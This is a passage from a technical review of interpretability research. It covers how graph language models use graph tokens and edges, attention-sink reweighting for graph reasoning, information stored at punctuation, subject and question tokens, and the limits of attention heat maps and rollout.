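| LLaGA | 84.3 | 81.5 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| GOFA | 70.0 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| InstructGLM | 82.4 | 56.4 | unusable | 14.6 | unusable |
| GraphGPT | 54.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 82.4 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 70.7 | 91.1 |

LLaGA handled rephrasing well, but renaming the labels reduced its accuracy from 84.3% to 13.5%. When asked for the least probable category, it still named the true category for 97.3% of the nodes it had previously classified correctly. It also named a category in 97% of cases when the prompt was about ducks.

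Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues suspect that LLaGA has memorised a direct mapping from graph tokens to labels. This is plausible because LLaGA's training rewards any vectors that make Vicuna produce the right label after one particular question. Those vectors may not describe the paper in a way that Vicuna could use to answer other questions.

High scores in the last two columns are harder to interpret than low ones, because a model that generally answers poorly can also get them. Any wrong answer to the reversed question counts as a success, and so does any nonsensical reply to the question about ducks, as long as it doesn't name a topic. GraphTranslator scores well on both but classifies only 26.6% of papers correctly under the original instruction.

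The changed instructions themselves are not too difficult. GPT-3.5, which received each paper's text instead of graph tokens, scored 66.8% with the original instruction, 60.3% with new labels and 89.6% on the reversed question.

Further training on rephrased instructions and new labels raised LLaGA's score with new labels to 89.9% on three citation networks. But its score on the reversed question stayed very low, at 1.6%, and it now replied to the unrelated sentence with a topic every time. The model had learned to follow the kinds of instruction in its training data, but little else.

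### Attacked edges

To test whether the models use the graph's connections, Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues changed edges with PRBCD, an algorithm that searches for the edge changes that most harm a prediction. For each node, it could change as many edges as the node had. They compared three of the language models with a GCN, a standard graph neural network. Cora-70 is the enlarged version of Cora, with 70 topics.

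| Model | Cora | PubMed | Cora-70 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.9 → 23.4 | 80.9 → 23.6 | 19.2 → 3.0 | 63.3 → 16.7 |
| LLaGA | 87.5 → 48.7 | 92.1 → 60.3 | – | 89.8 → 54.4 |
| GraphGPT | – | 80.7 → 80.5 | 18.7 → 21.0 | 49.7 → 50.7 |
| TEA-GLM | – | 79.5 → 79.2 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 45.8 → 45.8 |

The averages cover different datasets, but the models can be compared directly on PubMed, where the GCN lost 57 points and LLaGA lost 32, while GraphGPT and TEA-GLM lost less than half a point. If Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues optimised the attack against the GCN, as is common, this would partly explain why the GCN lost the most.

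LLaGA clearly uses its neighbour tokens. It scored 48.7% on Cora with the attacked edges, while a version that Chen and colleagues trained on the centre node alone scored 84.5%, so the wrong neighbours must have lowered its score. However, changing an edge also changes which papers appear in LLaGA's input, so the model may treat the neighbours as a collection of related texts and make little use of how they are connected.

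GraphGPT and TEA-GLM also receive the text of the node they classify, and the attack does not change this text. Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues conclude that both models rely mainly on it. The results are good evidence that the answers on PubMed hardly depend on the edges. The graph tokens could still matter, though, because they also encode the node's own features.

In TEA-GLM, the attack may not have changed the graph tokens much, because the graph network learned to tolerate missing edges. Comparing the tokens before and after the attack would show whether it affected the language model's input.

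Node classification is also a weak test of whether a model uses graph structure if the text alone identifies the topic. Petkar and colleagues therefore built CLEGR, a benchmark with about 54,000 questions on 1,000 fictional subway networks. Some questions only require looking up a fact about a station. Others require using the connections between stations, for example to find the shortest route that uses only air-conditioned lines.

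Graph language models did very well on the lookup questions, but on the reasoning questions they did no better than language models with a trained prompt vector and no graph tokens. All the models received the graph as text, so even those without graph tokens had access to its connections. The graph tokens therefore added little to the text description, but the models may still have used the graph's structure.

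### Stored structure and attention in GTEval

The failure to respond to edges may occur because the graph tokens contain no structural information. To check this, Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues trained GCNs to predict links, using graph tokens as the node features. The tokens worked about as well as the projector's input vectors, and better than random vectors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that graph tokens preserve structure.

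The comparison with random vectors doesn't fully support this. Papers that cite each other usually have similar texts, so vectors that encode only text would also help predict links. A comparison with those vectors would show how much structural information the tokens add. The evidence that tokens store topics is clearer, since LLaGA's tokens for papers on the same topic form tight clusters.

Zhongjian Zhang and colleagues measured attention in LLaGA and GraphGPT on Cora, with new labels and with the reversed question. They averaged it over heads in the first, middle and last three layers. Graph tokens received a noticeable share of attention in all three groups. LLaGA attended least to the words that distinguished the new instruction from the old one, such as "least probable". GraphGPT attended to them more and also adapted better to the changed instructions.

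Attention to the instruction matched behaviour in these two models, but attention to the graph did not distinguish them in the same way. Both attended to their graph tokens, yet attacking the edges greatly reduced LLaGA's accuracy and barely changed GraphGPT's. A graph token can hold a paper's own text as well as information about its neighbours, and an attention weight does not show which the model uses.

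### Shuffled connections in a prompt

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, used prompts that describe in words which nodes connect but still represent each node as a single vector. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on samples with one centre node, eight neighbours and eight further nodes for each neighbour.

They tested four datasets. The task is to predict topics in PubMed and WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia pages, and product ratings in Amazon-Ratings, which links products that people buy together. In Roman-Empire, the nodes are words in an article, the edges are grammatical dependencies, and the task is to name each word's syntactic role.

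Fine-tuning changed how the model distributed attention over node tokens. On WikiCS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention distributions before and after training was 0.031 for node tokens and 0.004 for text tokens. On Roman-Empire, the values were 0.010 and 0.006, and the average attention to node tokens did not change significantly. These shifts are small, but Guan and colleagues take them as a sign that the model had begun to recognise graph data.

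They then disrupted the connections to different degrees. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Change to the connections | WikiCS | PubMed | Amazon-Ratings | Roman-Empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 83.7 | 44.9 | 80.9 |
| Neighbours exchange all the nodes below them | 78.5 | 83.6 | 39.8 | 79.2 |
| Neighbours exchange random numbers of these nodes | 79.1 | 83.6 | 39.8 | 79.1 |
| Direct and second-level neighbours mixed | 76.7 | 77.0 | 39.8 | 62.9 |
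| Unrelated nodes brought in | 70.8 | 78.4 | 39.1 | 57.8 |

Guan and colleagues write that shuffling the connections had almost no effect on performance. This is true of the two milder changes on WikiCS and PubMed, where accuracy moved by at most half a point. Two other language models, Vicuna-7B and a Llama 3 model, gave the same result on these datasets. On Amazon-Ratings, accuracy fell by about five points after the mildest change, but only with Llama 2.

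The milder changes keep the same nodes in the prompt and the same direct neighbours for the centre node, altering only which second-level node is attached to which neighbour. If linked papers mostly share a topic, these attachments add little information about the centre paper's topic, and even a model that read every edge correctly might not need them. However, Guan and colleagues report that graph networks lost accuracy steadily as the disruption increased.

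In Roman-Empire, linked words usually have different roles, so it matters more which words are connected and how. Mixing the levels lowered accuracy by 18 points there, compared with 2 on WikiCS. The same type of model can therefore use connections when they help with the task.

One attention measure matched this difference. After training, neighbours attended more to the centre node on Roman-Empire and less on the datasets where the connections had little effect.

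But attention hardly changed when the graph was disrupted. In a smaller sample from Roman-Empire, the first neighbour's attention to the centre was 0.023 with the correct graph, 0.022 after the levels were mixed and 0.023 with unrelated nodes, so an analyst could not have told from these scores that the graph was wrong. Accuracy in the main experiment fell from 80.9% with the correct graph to 62.9% with mixed levels and 57.8% with unrelated nodes.

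The layout of the prompt had a stronger influence. When Guan and colleagues padded and shuffled the inputs to separate a node's position from its role, attention between nodes rose sharply towards the end of the list, regardless of which nodes were there. Attention from text to nodes followed the graph more closely, peaking at the direct neighbours.

Some attention maps also contained a bright diagonal line away from the main diagonal. Guan and colleagues suggest that it may reflect paths in the graph. The line could also come from regular spacing, because each neighbour has the same number of nodes below it. A head that attends to the position a fixed number of places back would produce such a line for any graph.

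In a further experiment, they trained and tested models in which node tokens could attend only to nodes within a set number of edges. With the best limit for each dataset, and with tokens still attending only to earlier ones, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 83.1% on Roman-Empire, from 77.5% to 78.9% on WikiCS and from 82.9% to 83.4% on PubMed. Models without this limit had apparently failed to use a little of the information in the connections between nodes.

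### Moving attention off the sink

*SLASH the Sink* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) interprets attention maps more favourably. It studies ordinary language models that read a graph as a list of edges, such as (0, 1) (0, 3) (2, 3). In Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, some middle-layer heads show a sawtooth pattern next to the bright column at the first token, the attention sink. The paper argues that the models reconstruct the graph internally but that the sink drowns out the result.

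Their argument starts from a simplified attention output. If every token gives the sink the same weight $\lambda$, the sink adds the same vector to every output, and only the remaining $1-\lambda$ can differ. Two tokens' outputs are then only $1-\lambda$ times as far apart as they would be without the sink. Liu and colleagues reverse this by scaling the sink's weight by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and dividing the freed attention among the other tokens:

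$$\alpha'_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \gamma\,\alpha_{i,0} & \text{for the first token } (j=0)\\[4pt] \alpha_{i,j}\left(1+\dfrac{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha_{i,0}}{1-\alpha_{i,0}}\right) & \text{for all others} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.70, tokens from related edges have 0.20 and unrelated tokens have 0.10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the sink drops to 0.35 and the others rise to about 0.43 and 0.22.

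The method, called SLASH, requires no training. Liu and colleagues chose $\gamma$ for each model-task pair using a small, separate set of examples. The table shows accuracy in percent on some of the nine tasks in GraphInstruct, a benchmark of graph problems.

| Model | Is there a cycle? | Are two nodes connected? | Is the graph bipartite? | Shortest path | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
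| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.0 → 57.3 | 34.0 → 34.0 | 0.5 → 23.5 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 8.5 → 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 → 68.0 | 73.0 → 79.7 | 23.5 → 54.7 | 1.8 → 1.5 | 28.2 → 35.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.5 → 69.0 | 42.0 → 38.8 | 4.8 → 19.5 | 1.8 → 2.5 | 15.1 → 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.5 → 90.5 | 53.7 → 85.8 | 17.7 → 57.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.4 → 36.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5 → 74.0 | 21.7 → 73.3 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 2.5 → 3.7 | 20.2 → 29.8 |

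Models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on graph problems hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that this fine-tuning had already aligned the models' attention with the graph.

### What the sawtooth pattern follows

Before looking for the pattern, Liu and colleagues rearranged each list so that edges with the same source node were next to each other. They then compared the attention maps with a matrix they call the token-level adjacency matrix. It marks two tokens as related if they belong to edges with the same source node. In the list above, it links (0, 1) with (0, 3), but not (0, 3) with (2, 3), although both contain node 3.

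In a rearranged list, the marked pairs therefore form blocks along the diagonal. A head that attends mostly to nearby text would match much of this matrix without representing the graph. To reproduce each block's sharp edges, it would also have to detect where the source number changes, perhaps by matching repeated numbers. A shopping list grouped by customer might produce the same pattern. Finding a cycle or a path requires combining edges from different sources, and the matrix leaves out most of the links between such edges.

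Selecting heads makes a match more likely. Liu and colleagues searched all heads for complex attention patterns that fit the matrix, and a large model has many heads that attend locally. A simpler score could favour heads that attend only along the main diagonal, so they smoothed the maps and penalised attention outside the blocks. But the smoothed score still rewards attention within a block of neighbouring text.

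As their main control for layout, they applied SLASH to lists without the rearrangement, and the improvements remained. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on cycles rose from 31.5% to 84.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's on bipartite graphs rose from 24.3% to 54.8%. The benefit of moving attention off the sink therefore does not depend on placing related edges side by side.

However, this control tests the intervention and does not show what the pattern represents. Liu and colleagues write that the rearrangement makes the pattern observable. Even in an unarranged list, SLASH raises attention to all tokens other than the sink by the same factor, so it does not favour related edges over unrelated ones. In the example above, the ratio between them stays at two to one.

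If the selected heads hold the reconstructed graph, strengthening those heads alone should help. Doing so helped Llama-3.1-8B somewhat, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on cycles from 39.5% to 14.3%. The jump to 90.5% came from changing every head in the layers that contain the selected ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how heads in a layer work together. A less specific explanation also fits the result. These layers may normally add too little to the hidden state, and SLASH may help by amplifying their output, whatever it contains.

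The choice of layers mattered in some models. Changing all layers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on bipartite graphs to 0.8%, compared with 54.7% when only the selected layers were changed. For Qwen3-8B, changing all layers worked nearly as well as changing the selected ones on cycles, and better on bipartite graphs. Liu and colleagues did not test the same number of randomly chosen layers, which would show whether fitting the matrix is a useful criterion for selecting them.

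Another experiment removed attention to everything except the sink and tokens from edges with the same source. With SLASH, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on cycles stayed about the same (68.0% and 68.6%), but Qwen3-8B's fell from 90.5% to 83.8%. At least in Qwen3-8B, the attention that Liu and colleagues classify as noise was useful.

### Graph reasoning or usable answers

Some of the improvement may come from the form of the answers. The largest gains were on yes-or-no questions, while tasks that require a number or an ordering barely improved. Qwen3-8B still scored zero on shortest paths, ordering the nodes and a task about triangles.

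The results on molecules are similar. Liu and colleagues described atoms and bonds as a graph and asked yes-or-no questions about each molecule. On Tox21, a test of toxicity, SLASH raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.3% to 48.5%, which is roughly the level of guessing. Most other models scored about 50%, so 0.3% suggests that the unmodified model rarely gave a usable answer.

On a question about HIV, three unmodified models each scored 93.2%, and a model specialised in molecules scored 6.8%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the first three models always answered "no" and the fourth always answered "yes". Reporting the shares of usable answers, "yes" answers and "no" answers would show whether a higher score came from better reasoning, better formatting or a change in the default answer.

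SLASH also changed accuracy on a sentiment task in which the graph was a sentence's syntax tree, which Liu and colleagues consider irrelevant to sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 58.3%, but Qwen3-8B's rose from 51.3% to 61.3%. If the syntax tree is irrelevant to the task, Qwen3-8B's ten-point gain is hard to attribute to recovered graph structure.

The experiments show that the normal amount of attention to the sink can work poorly for these prompts. An amount that suits ordinary text may suppress useful output on edge lists. It is still unknown whether that output represents the graph's connections.

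### Separating layout from connections

Other experiments confirm that layout strongly affects how models handle written graphs. In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026), changing only the order of the nodes lowered one model's accuracy from 94.0% to 37.3%.

Models can also learn to rely on how a graph is written out. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) examined a bipartite matching task in which the benchmark always numbered the nodes on each side consecutively. When they renumbered the nodes without changing the graphs, models fine-tuned on graph problems became less accurate, which shows that part of their earlier accuracy had come from the numbering.

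Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, explain why distance in the text matters. Many language models encode position by rotating queries and keys, with an angle that depends on the position. When two tokens are far apart, their rotations no longer line up, so even a good match between query and key gets a lower score. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the original score that remains at a distance of $\delta$ tokens is about

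$$r(\delta) \approx 1-\frac{\ln\delta+0.58}{\ln b}$$

where $b$ is a constant of the model. With $b = 10{,}000$, about 44% remains at 100 tokens and 36% at 200. Many graphs have no ordering that keeps all neighbours close together, so some connected nodes inevitably end up far apart in the text.

To counteract this, Loveland and colleagues add a bonus to the attention score between tokens of different nodes. The bonus is proportional to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between the nodes. Unlike SLASH, this method favours tokens according to the graph, regardless of their position in the text.

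They tested it on a task in which the prompt lists nodes' labels and connections, and the model must name the most common label among one node's neighbours. On graphs from Cora, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 87.9% for Ministral-3B and from 83.3% to 90.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. On ordinary node classification, the largest gain was 5 points.

These results are better evidence that attention between connected nodes can help a model use the connections. They are not conclusive, because neighbouring papers in Cora often share a topic, so the most common label in the whole prompt will often be right too. A bonus based on a randomly rewired graph would be a useful control. If it helped as much as the bonus based on the real graph, the gain would come from more attention to other nodes in general.

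## Information held at tokens that look unimportant

A heat map can also mislead by giving a low score to a token whose hidden state holds information the model uses. Language models gather information at tokens that seem to have little to do with the answer, such as full stops, fragments of names and the words of a routine instruction, and use it in later layers. Analysts easily overlook this because they judge a position by its input token. Even when a comma scores high, someone who knows about attention sinks may dismiss it as one.

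### Facts at the end of a name

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to find out how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. They stopped the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

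Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position already holds the relation by the time it draws on the subject. A heat map of that position's attention in late layers can therefore show little attention to "owned" even though the answer depends on that word.

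Attention sinks account for part of these drops. Blocking attention to the first position lowered the probability substantially, whatever word was there. When Geva and colleagues left that position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The effects of blocking the subject and the relation still had clear peaks.

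Within the subject, the last token matters most. "Pietro Mennea" consists of the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only "nea" can attend to the whole name. When GPT-2's final position could attend to only one subject token, the model usually made the same prediction if that token was the last one, but that prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was an earlier one.

To see what the last subject token holds, the researchers decoded its hidden state with the logit lens. They measured the share of the top 50 words that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. The best of the subject's input vectors averaged only 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J. For "Iron Man", the decoded words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

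Most of this content comes from the model's weights. When Geva and colleagues cancelled what ten early feed-forward networks added at the last subject token, the share of related words fell by about 88%. Cancelling the attention steps lowered it by less than 30%. A fragment like "nea" can therefore hold facts that are in none of the input words, and dividing credit among those words cannot show where the facts came from.

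The source of the facts may differ in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than feed-forward networks do.

### Sentiment at commas and names

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave the language model Pythia-2.8b short stories about two people. For example, one person hates parties and the other loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The researchers compared the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word, measuring how much higher it scored the correct one.

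They then replaced value vectors in the story with those from a version with the preferences reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend elsewhere. Replacing the values of the whole phrase "John hates parties," and its counterpart reduced the difference in scores by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the two commas reduced it by 37%. The commas therefore supplied about half the sentiment the model drew from these phrases.

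The stored copy became more important as more text followed it. In another version, each preference ended with a full stop, and Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant text after it. With no added text, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

Names also held information. Attention heads copied the preference to the second "John", near the end of the story, where later heads used it. In film reviews, the smallest GPT-2 gathered sentiment at the word "movie" in "Conclusion: This movie is".

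For a test on natural text, the researchers used film reviews from SST that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. They had previously found a direction in the hidden states along which positive and negative texts differ. Removing this direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full drop. Removing random directions from all tokens changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

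The comparison with random directions shows that the damage came from losing sentiment, not from the editing itself. Other neutral words after an opinion may also hold sentiment, so the result may not be specific to commas. Removing the sentiment direction from an equal number of those words would test this. The experiment may also underestimate how much sentiment the commas hold because, as *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, a single direction may not capture all of it.

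In the stories about parties, the heads that read the preference attended mostly to the comma, even after Tigges and colleagues weighted attention by the length of the value vectors. A heat map of those heads would correctly highlight the comma, but an analyst might still mistake it for an attention sink. Swapping the comma's values between stories distinguishes a sink from a token that carries information, because the swap would have changed nothing if the comma had supplied the same vector in every story.

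### Punctuation and articles in other models

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from one token. They combined the token's hidden states from all layers into a single vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text before the token from it. The score is the reconstruction loss:

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

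A lower loss means the hidden states hold more of the earlier text. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation marks and determiners such as articles had the lowest losses, while nouns had some of the highest. This is evidence about what information is stored, but the trained copy may recover details that the original model never uses.

In a second experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted such tokens from the text and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The table shows percent accuracy for two of the four models.

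| Deleted from the text | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, BABILong | Mistral-7B, BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| Articles | 41.5 | 41.3 | 38.9 | 36.8 |
| Punctuation | 41.9 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| Stopwords (common function words) | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 35.1 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 31.4 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 31.2 |

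Deleting articles had little effect in these two models, and deleting punctuation mattered mainly on BABILong. Deleting stopwords had a larger effect, but stopword lists usually include words such as "not" and "in", which can change the answer. Having GPT-4o select the words to delete was meant to spare such words. But for Mistral-7B on BABILong, GPT-4o's deletions did slightly more damage than deleting every stopword and punctuation mark, which suggests that GPT-4o may have changed the long texts in other ways.

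Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report a control in which they deleted the same number of content words. Deleting a token from the text also makes the input ungrammatical and removes the token before it has stored anything. The drops are therefore compatible with the model storing information at these tokens, but they do not test whether it does. Dangal and Shakya did include a control when they compared prepositions with content words, and the results differed between models.

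In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the hidden states of all full stops and question marks to zero at one layer, or kept only those and set all others to zero. These tokens were both necessary and sufficient in five of twelve layers in GPT-2, but in only one of 24 in DeepSeek and none in Gemma.

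Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark in the last five layers. In the example, the question mark ends the prompt, and a language model computes its answer at the last position. If the other prompts also end with a question mark, the hidden state at that position must hold the answer by the final layers, whatever the token is. Full stops were necessary only in the first five layers, where setting them to zero might also have removed attention sinks.

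Swapping hidden states gives better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the hidden state of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with that of the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answer followed the replacement about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. In both models, swapping the words of the sentence stopped changing the answer at around the same depth, as expected if the full stop had taken over their content. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had little effect at any layer. Some models therefore store information at full stops, but we can't assume that an untested model does.

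### Objects and the patches around them

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a vision-language model holds information about an object in the patches that show it. They used pictures in which the object covered roughly 2% to 4% of the area. To exclude pictures whose surroundings alone gave the object away, they kept only those in which the model recognised the object but failed to do so once noise covered it.

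They replaced selected image tokens with an average image token before the language model's first layer. This removes a token's specific content but keeps its vector at a normal size. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's correct identifications that became wrong.

| Replaced image tokens (average number) | Free description | "Is there a …?" | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (13) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
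| Object and adjacent patches (33) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Highest integrated gradients (40) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Highest integrated gradients (100) | 76.9 | 51.3 | 84.4 |
| Random (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| High-norm tokens (3) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The model could usually still name the object after all the patches that showed it were removed. Also removing the adjacent patches, which look like background, more than doubled the damage in every test. The image encoder had apparently spread information about the object to neighbouring patches. About 100 tokens chosen by integrated gradients had to be removed to do as much damage as removing these 33, so even an attribution method that follows the whole computation missed some of the relevant patches.

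The values in the first two columns are consistent with a sample of only about 40 pictures, although 4,318 had passed the filter. Another model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern, apparently with several hundred pictures. The high-norm tokens had a small effect in these tests, which used questions about small objects. This fits the view that those tokens hold global content.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the replacement on three models, including InternVL models. Naming an object and locating it both depended on the object's tokens, but locating it depended on them more.

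Neo and colleagues also used the logit lens on LLaVA-1.5. In the best layer for each picture (layer 26 on average), 23.7% of an object's patches decoded to the word for its class, compared with 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. Some background patches decoded to numbers that matched the number of objects. Replacing those tokens did not change the description, and the numbers still appeared at those positions. The language model therefore probably produced the numbers itself but did not use them for its answer.

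### Image content in the words of the question

Neo and colleagues next left the image tokens in place and blocked LLaVA's last position from attending to the object and its adjacent patches in all layers. The model lost 33% of its correct answers to the open questions, compared with 87% when the same patches were replaced. Most of the information about the object must therefore be able to reach the answer through other positions.

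Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, identified the question's words as one such route. They asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 pictures, with and without different paths blocked. A language model then listed the objects in the original and new descriptions and compared the lists, resulting in an F1 score of 1 if they matched and 0 if they shared nothing.

When attention from the generated words to the image was blocked in every layer, the F1 score was 0.4. Information about the picture could reach the generated words only through the question's tokens, yet the model still mentioned a black cat in a white sink. It left out the tap and the toothpaste, and in another description it called a white cap black. The words "describe the image" are the same for every picture, so the information at their positions must have come from the image tokens.

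When Kaduri and colleagues instead stopped the question from attending to the image, the score fell to zero, even though the generated words could still attend to every patch. They conclude that the question's tokens are an essential store of information about the image. But in the example outputs, the model refused to answer, saying that it could not see an image or just repeating "I'm sorry". The model may have needed the question's tokens only to detect that an image was present, which would take much less information than describing it. Replacing the question's hidden states with those from a different image would show whether their specific content matters when the image is available.

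Question tokens made up less than 5% of the input but received over 60% of the attention from the generated words. Some of this attention may have gone to an attention sink in the text. A heat map drawn over the picture leaves out the question tokens.

Kaduri and colleagues also tested what kind of content the question's tokens store. They kept the hidden states from the prompt "describe the image" and used them to answer new yes-or-no questions from the MME benchmark, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

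| Available to the model | Average of ten tasks | Type of scene | Object present? | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 84.8 | 83.5 | 98.3 | 86.7 |
| Question tokens and the 5% most attended image tokens | 81.5 | 83.0 | 91.7 | 80.0 |
| Question tokens only | 61.0 | 73.5 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| The 2% most attended image tokens only | 62.4 | 80.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |

The question tokens alone were fairly useful for recognising the type of scene, but little better than guessing for detecting whether an object was present, and no better than guessing for identifying its colour. The model needed image tokens for most details, and a small share of highly attended ones was enough. So attention picked out useful patches here, although a comparison with random patches would show how selective it was.

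### The route through the layers

The experiments that locate these transfers show where information comes from, where the model holds it and when later positions use it.

| Task and model | Source | Position that holds it | When the output position draws on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, GPT-2 | Early feed-forward networks | Last token of the subject | Middle and upper layers |
| Sentiment in reviews, smallest GPT-2 | Adjective and verb | The second "movie" | After layer 7 of 12 |
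| Small objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image encoder | Object and adjacent patches | Mostly layers 15 to 24 of 32 |
| Descriptions, InternVL2-76B | Image tokens | Question tokens for the main content, image tokens for details | Image tokens in layers 20 to 40 |

In InternVL2-76B, blocking all the text from attending to the image tokens after layer 40 hardly lowered the F1 score, which stayed at about 0.8. Kaduri and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to ambiguity in how the judge identified objects. The score was still 0.75 to 0.81 when the text could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the model's layers.

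When a model stops needing the image varies by model and task. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the object and its adjacent patches in layers 21 to 31 still made 11% of the correct answers wrong. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that the hidden states of image tokens settle early, but the need for these tokens depends strongly on the task.

*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that when only some image tokens are blocked, their content can still reach the text through the unblocked ones.

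### Why last-layer attention misses the source

Suppose a model has 20 layers and the answer depends on a fact that only token A holds at the start. In layer 5, token B puts 0.8 of its attention on A and 0.2 on itself. In layer 20, the output position puts 0.9 on B and 0.1 on itself. In all other layers, each position attends only to itself.

The heat map of layer 20 shows B at 0.9 and A at 0, just as the map for "The film was not good" highlighted only "good". Experiments can also miss A if they block the wrong path or intervene too late:

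| Intervention | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Stop the output position from attending to A in all layers | None |
| Stop the output position from attending to B in layer 20 | Fact lost |
| Stop B from attending to A in layers 1 to 10 | Fact lost |
| Stop B from attending to A in layers 11 to 20 | None |
| Blank A's hidden state after layer 5 | None |
| Delete A from the text | Fact lost |

In attention knockout, information may already have moved between two positions before the blocked layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this limit and blocked several consecutive layers to reduce the risk.

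### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is an attempt to trace such routes from the attention weights alone. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it, with extra weights to represent the residual connections. In the common version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes, one averages each layer's attention over its heads to get a matrix $\bar A^{\ell}$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the results across the $L$ layers:

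$$\hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac12\,\bar A^{\ell} + \tfrac12\, I, \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}$$

In the example, B's row in layer 5 becomes 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The output position's row in layer 20 becomes 0.45 for B and 0.55 for itself. Multiplying the weights gives A a credit of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 and B a credit of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. Rollout therefore gives credit to A, which the last-layer map missed, but still ranks it below B, which only passed the fact on.

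This is because rollout uses fixed shares for the residual connection and ignores the value vectors. If A's value vector were ten times as long as B's, the credits would be the same. Rollout also omits the feed-forward networks, which supplied most of the facts in Geva and colleagues' experiments. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

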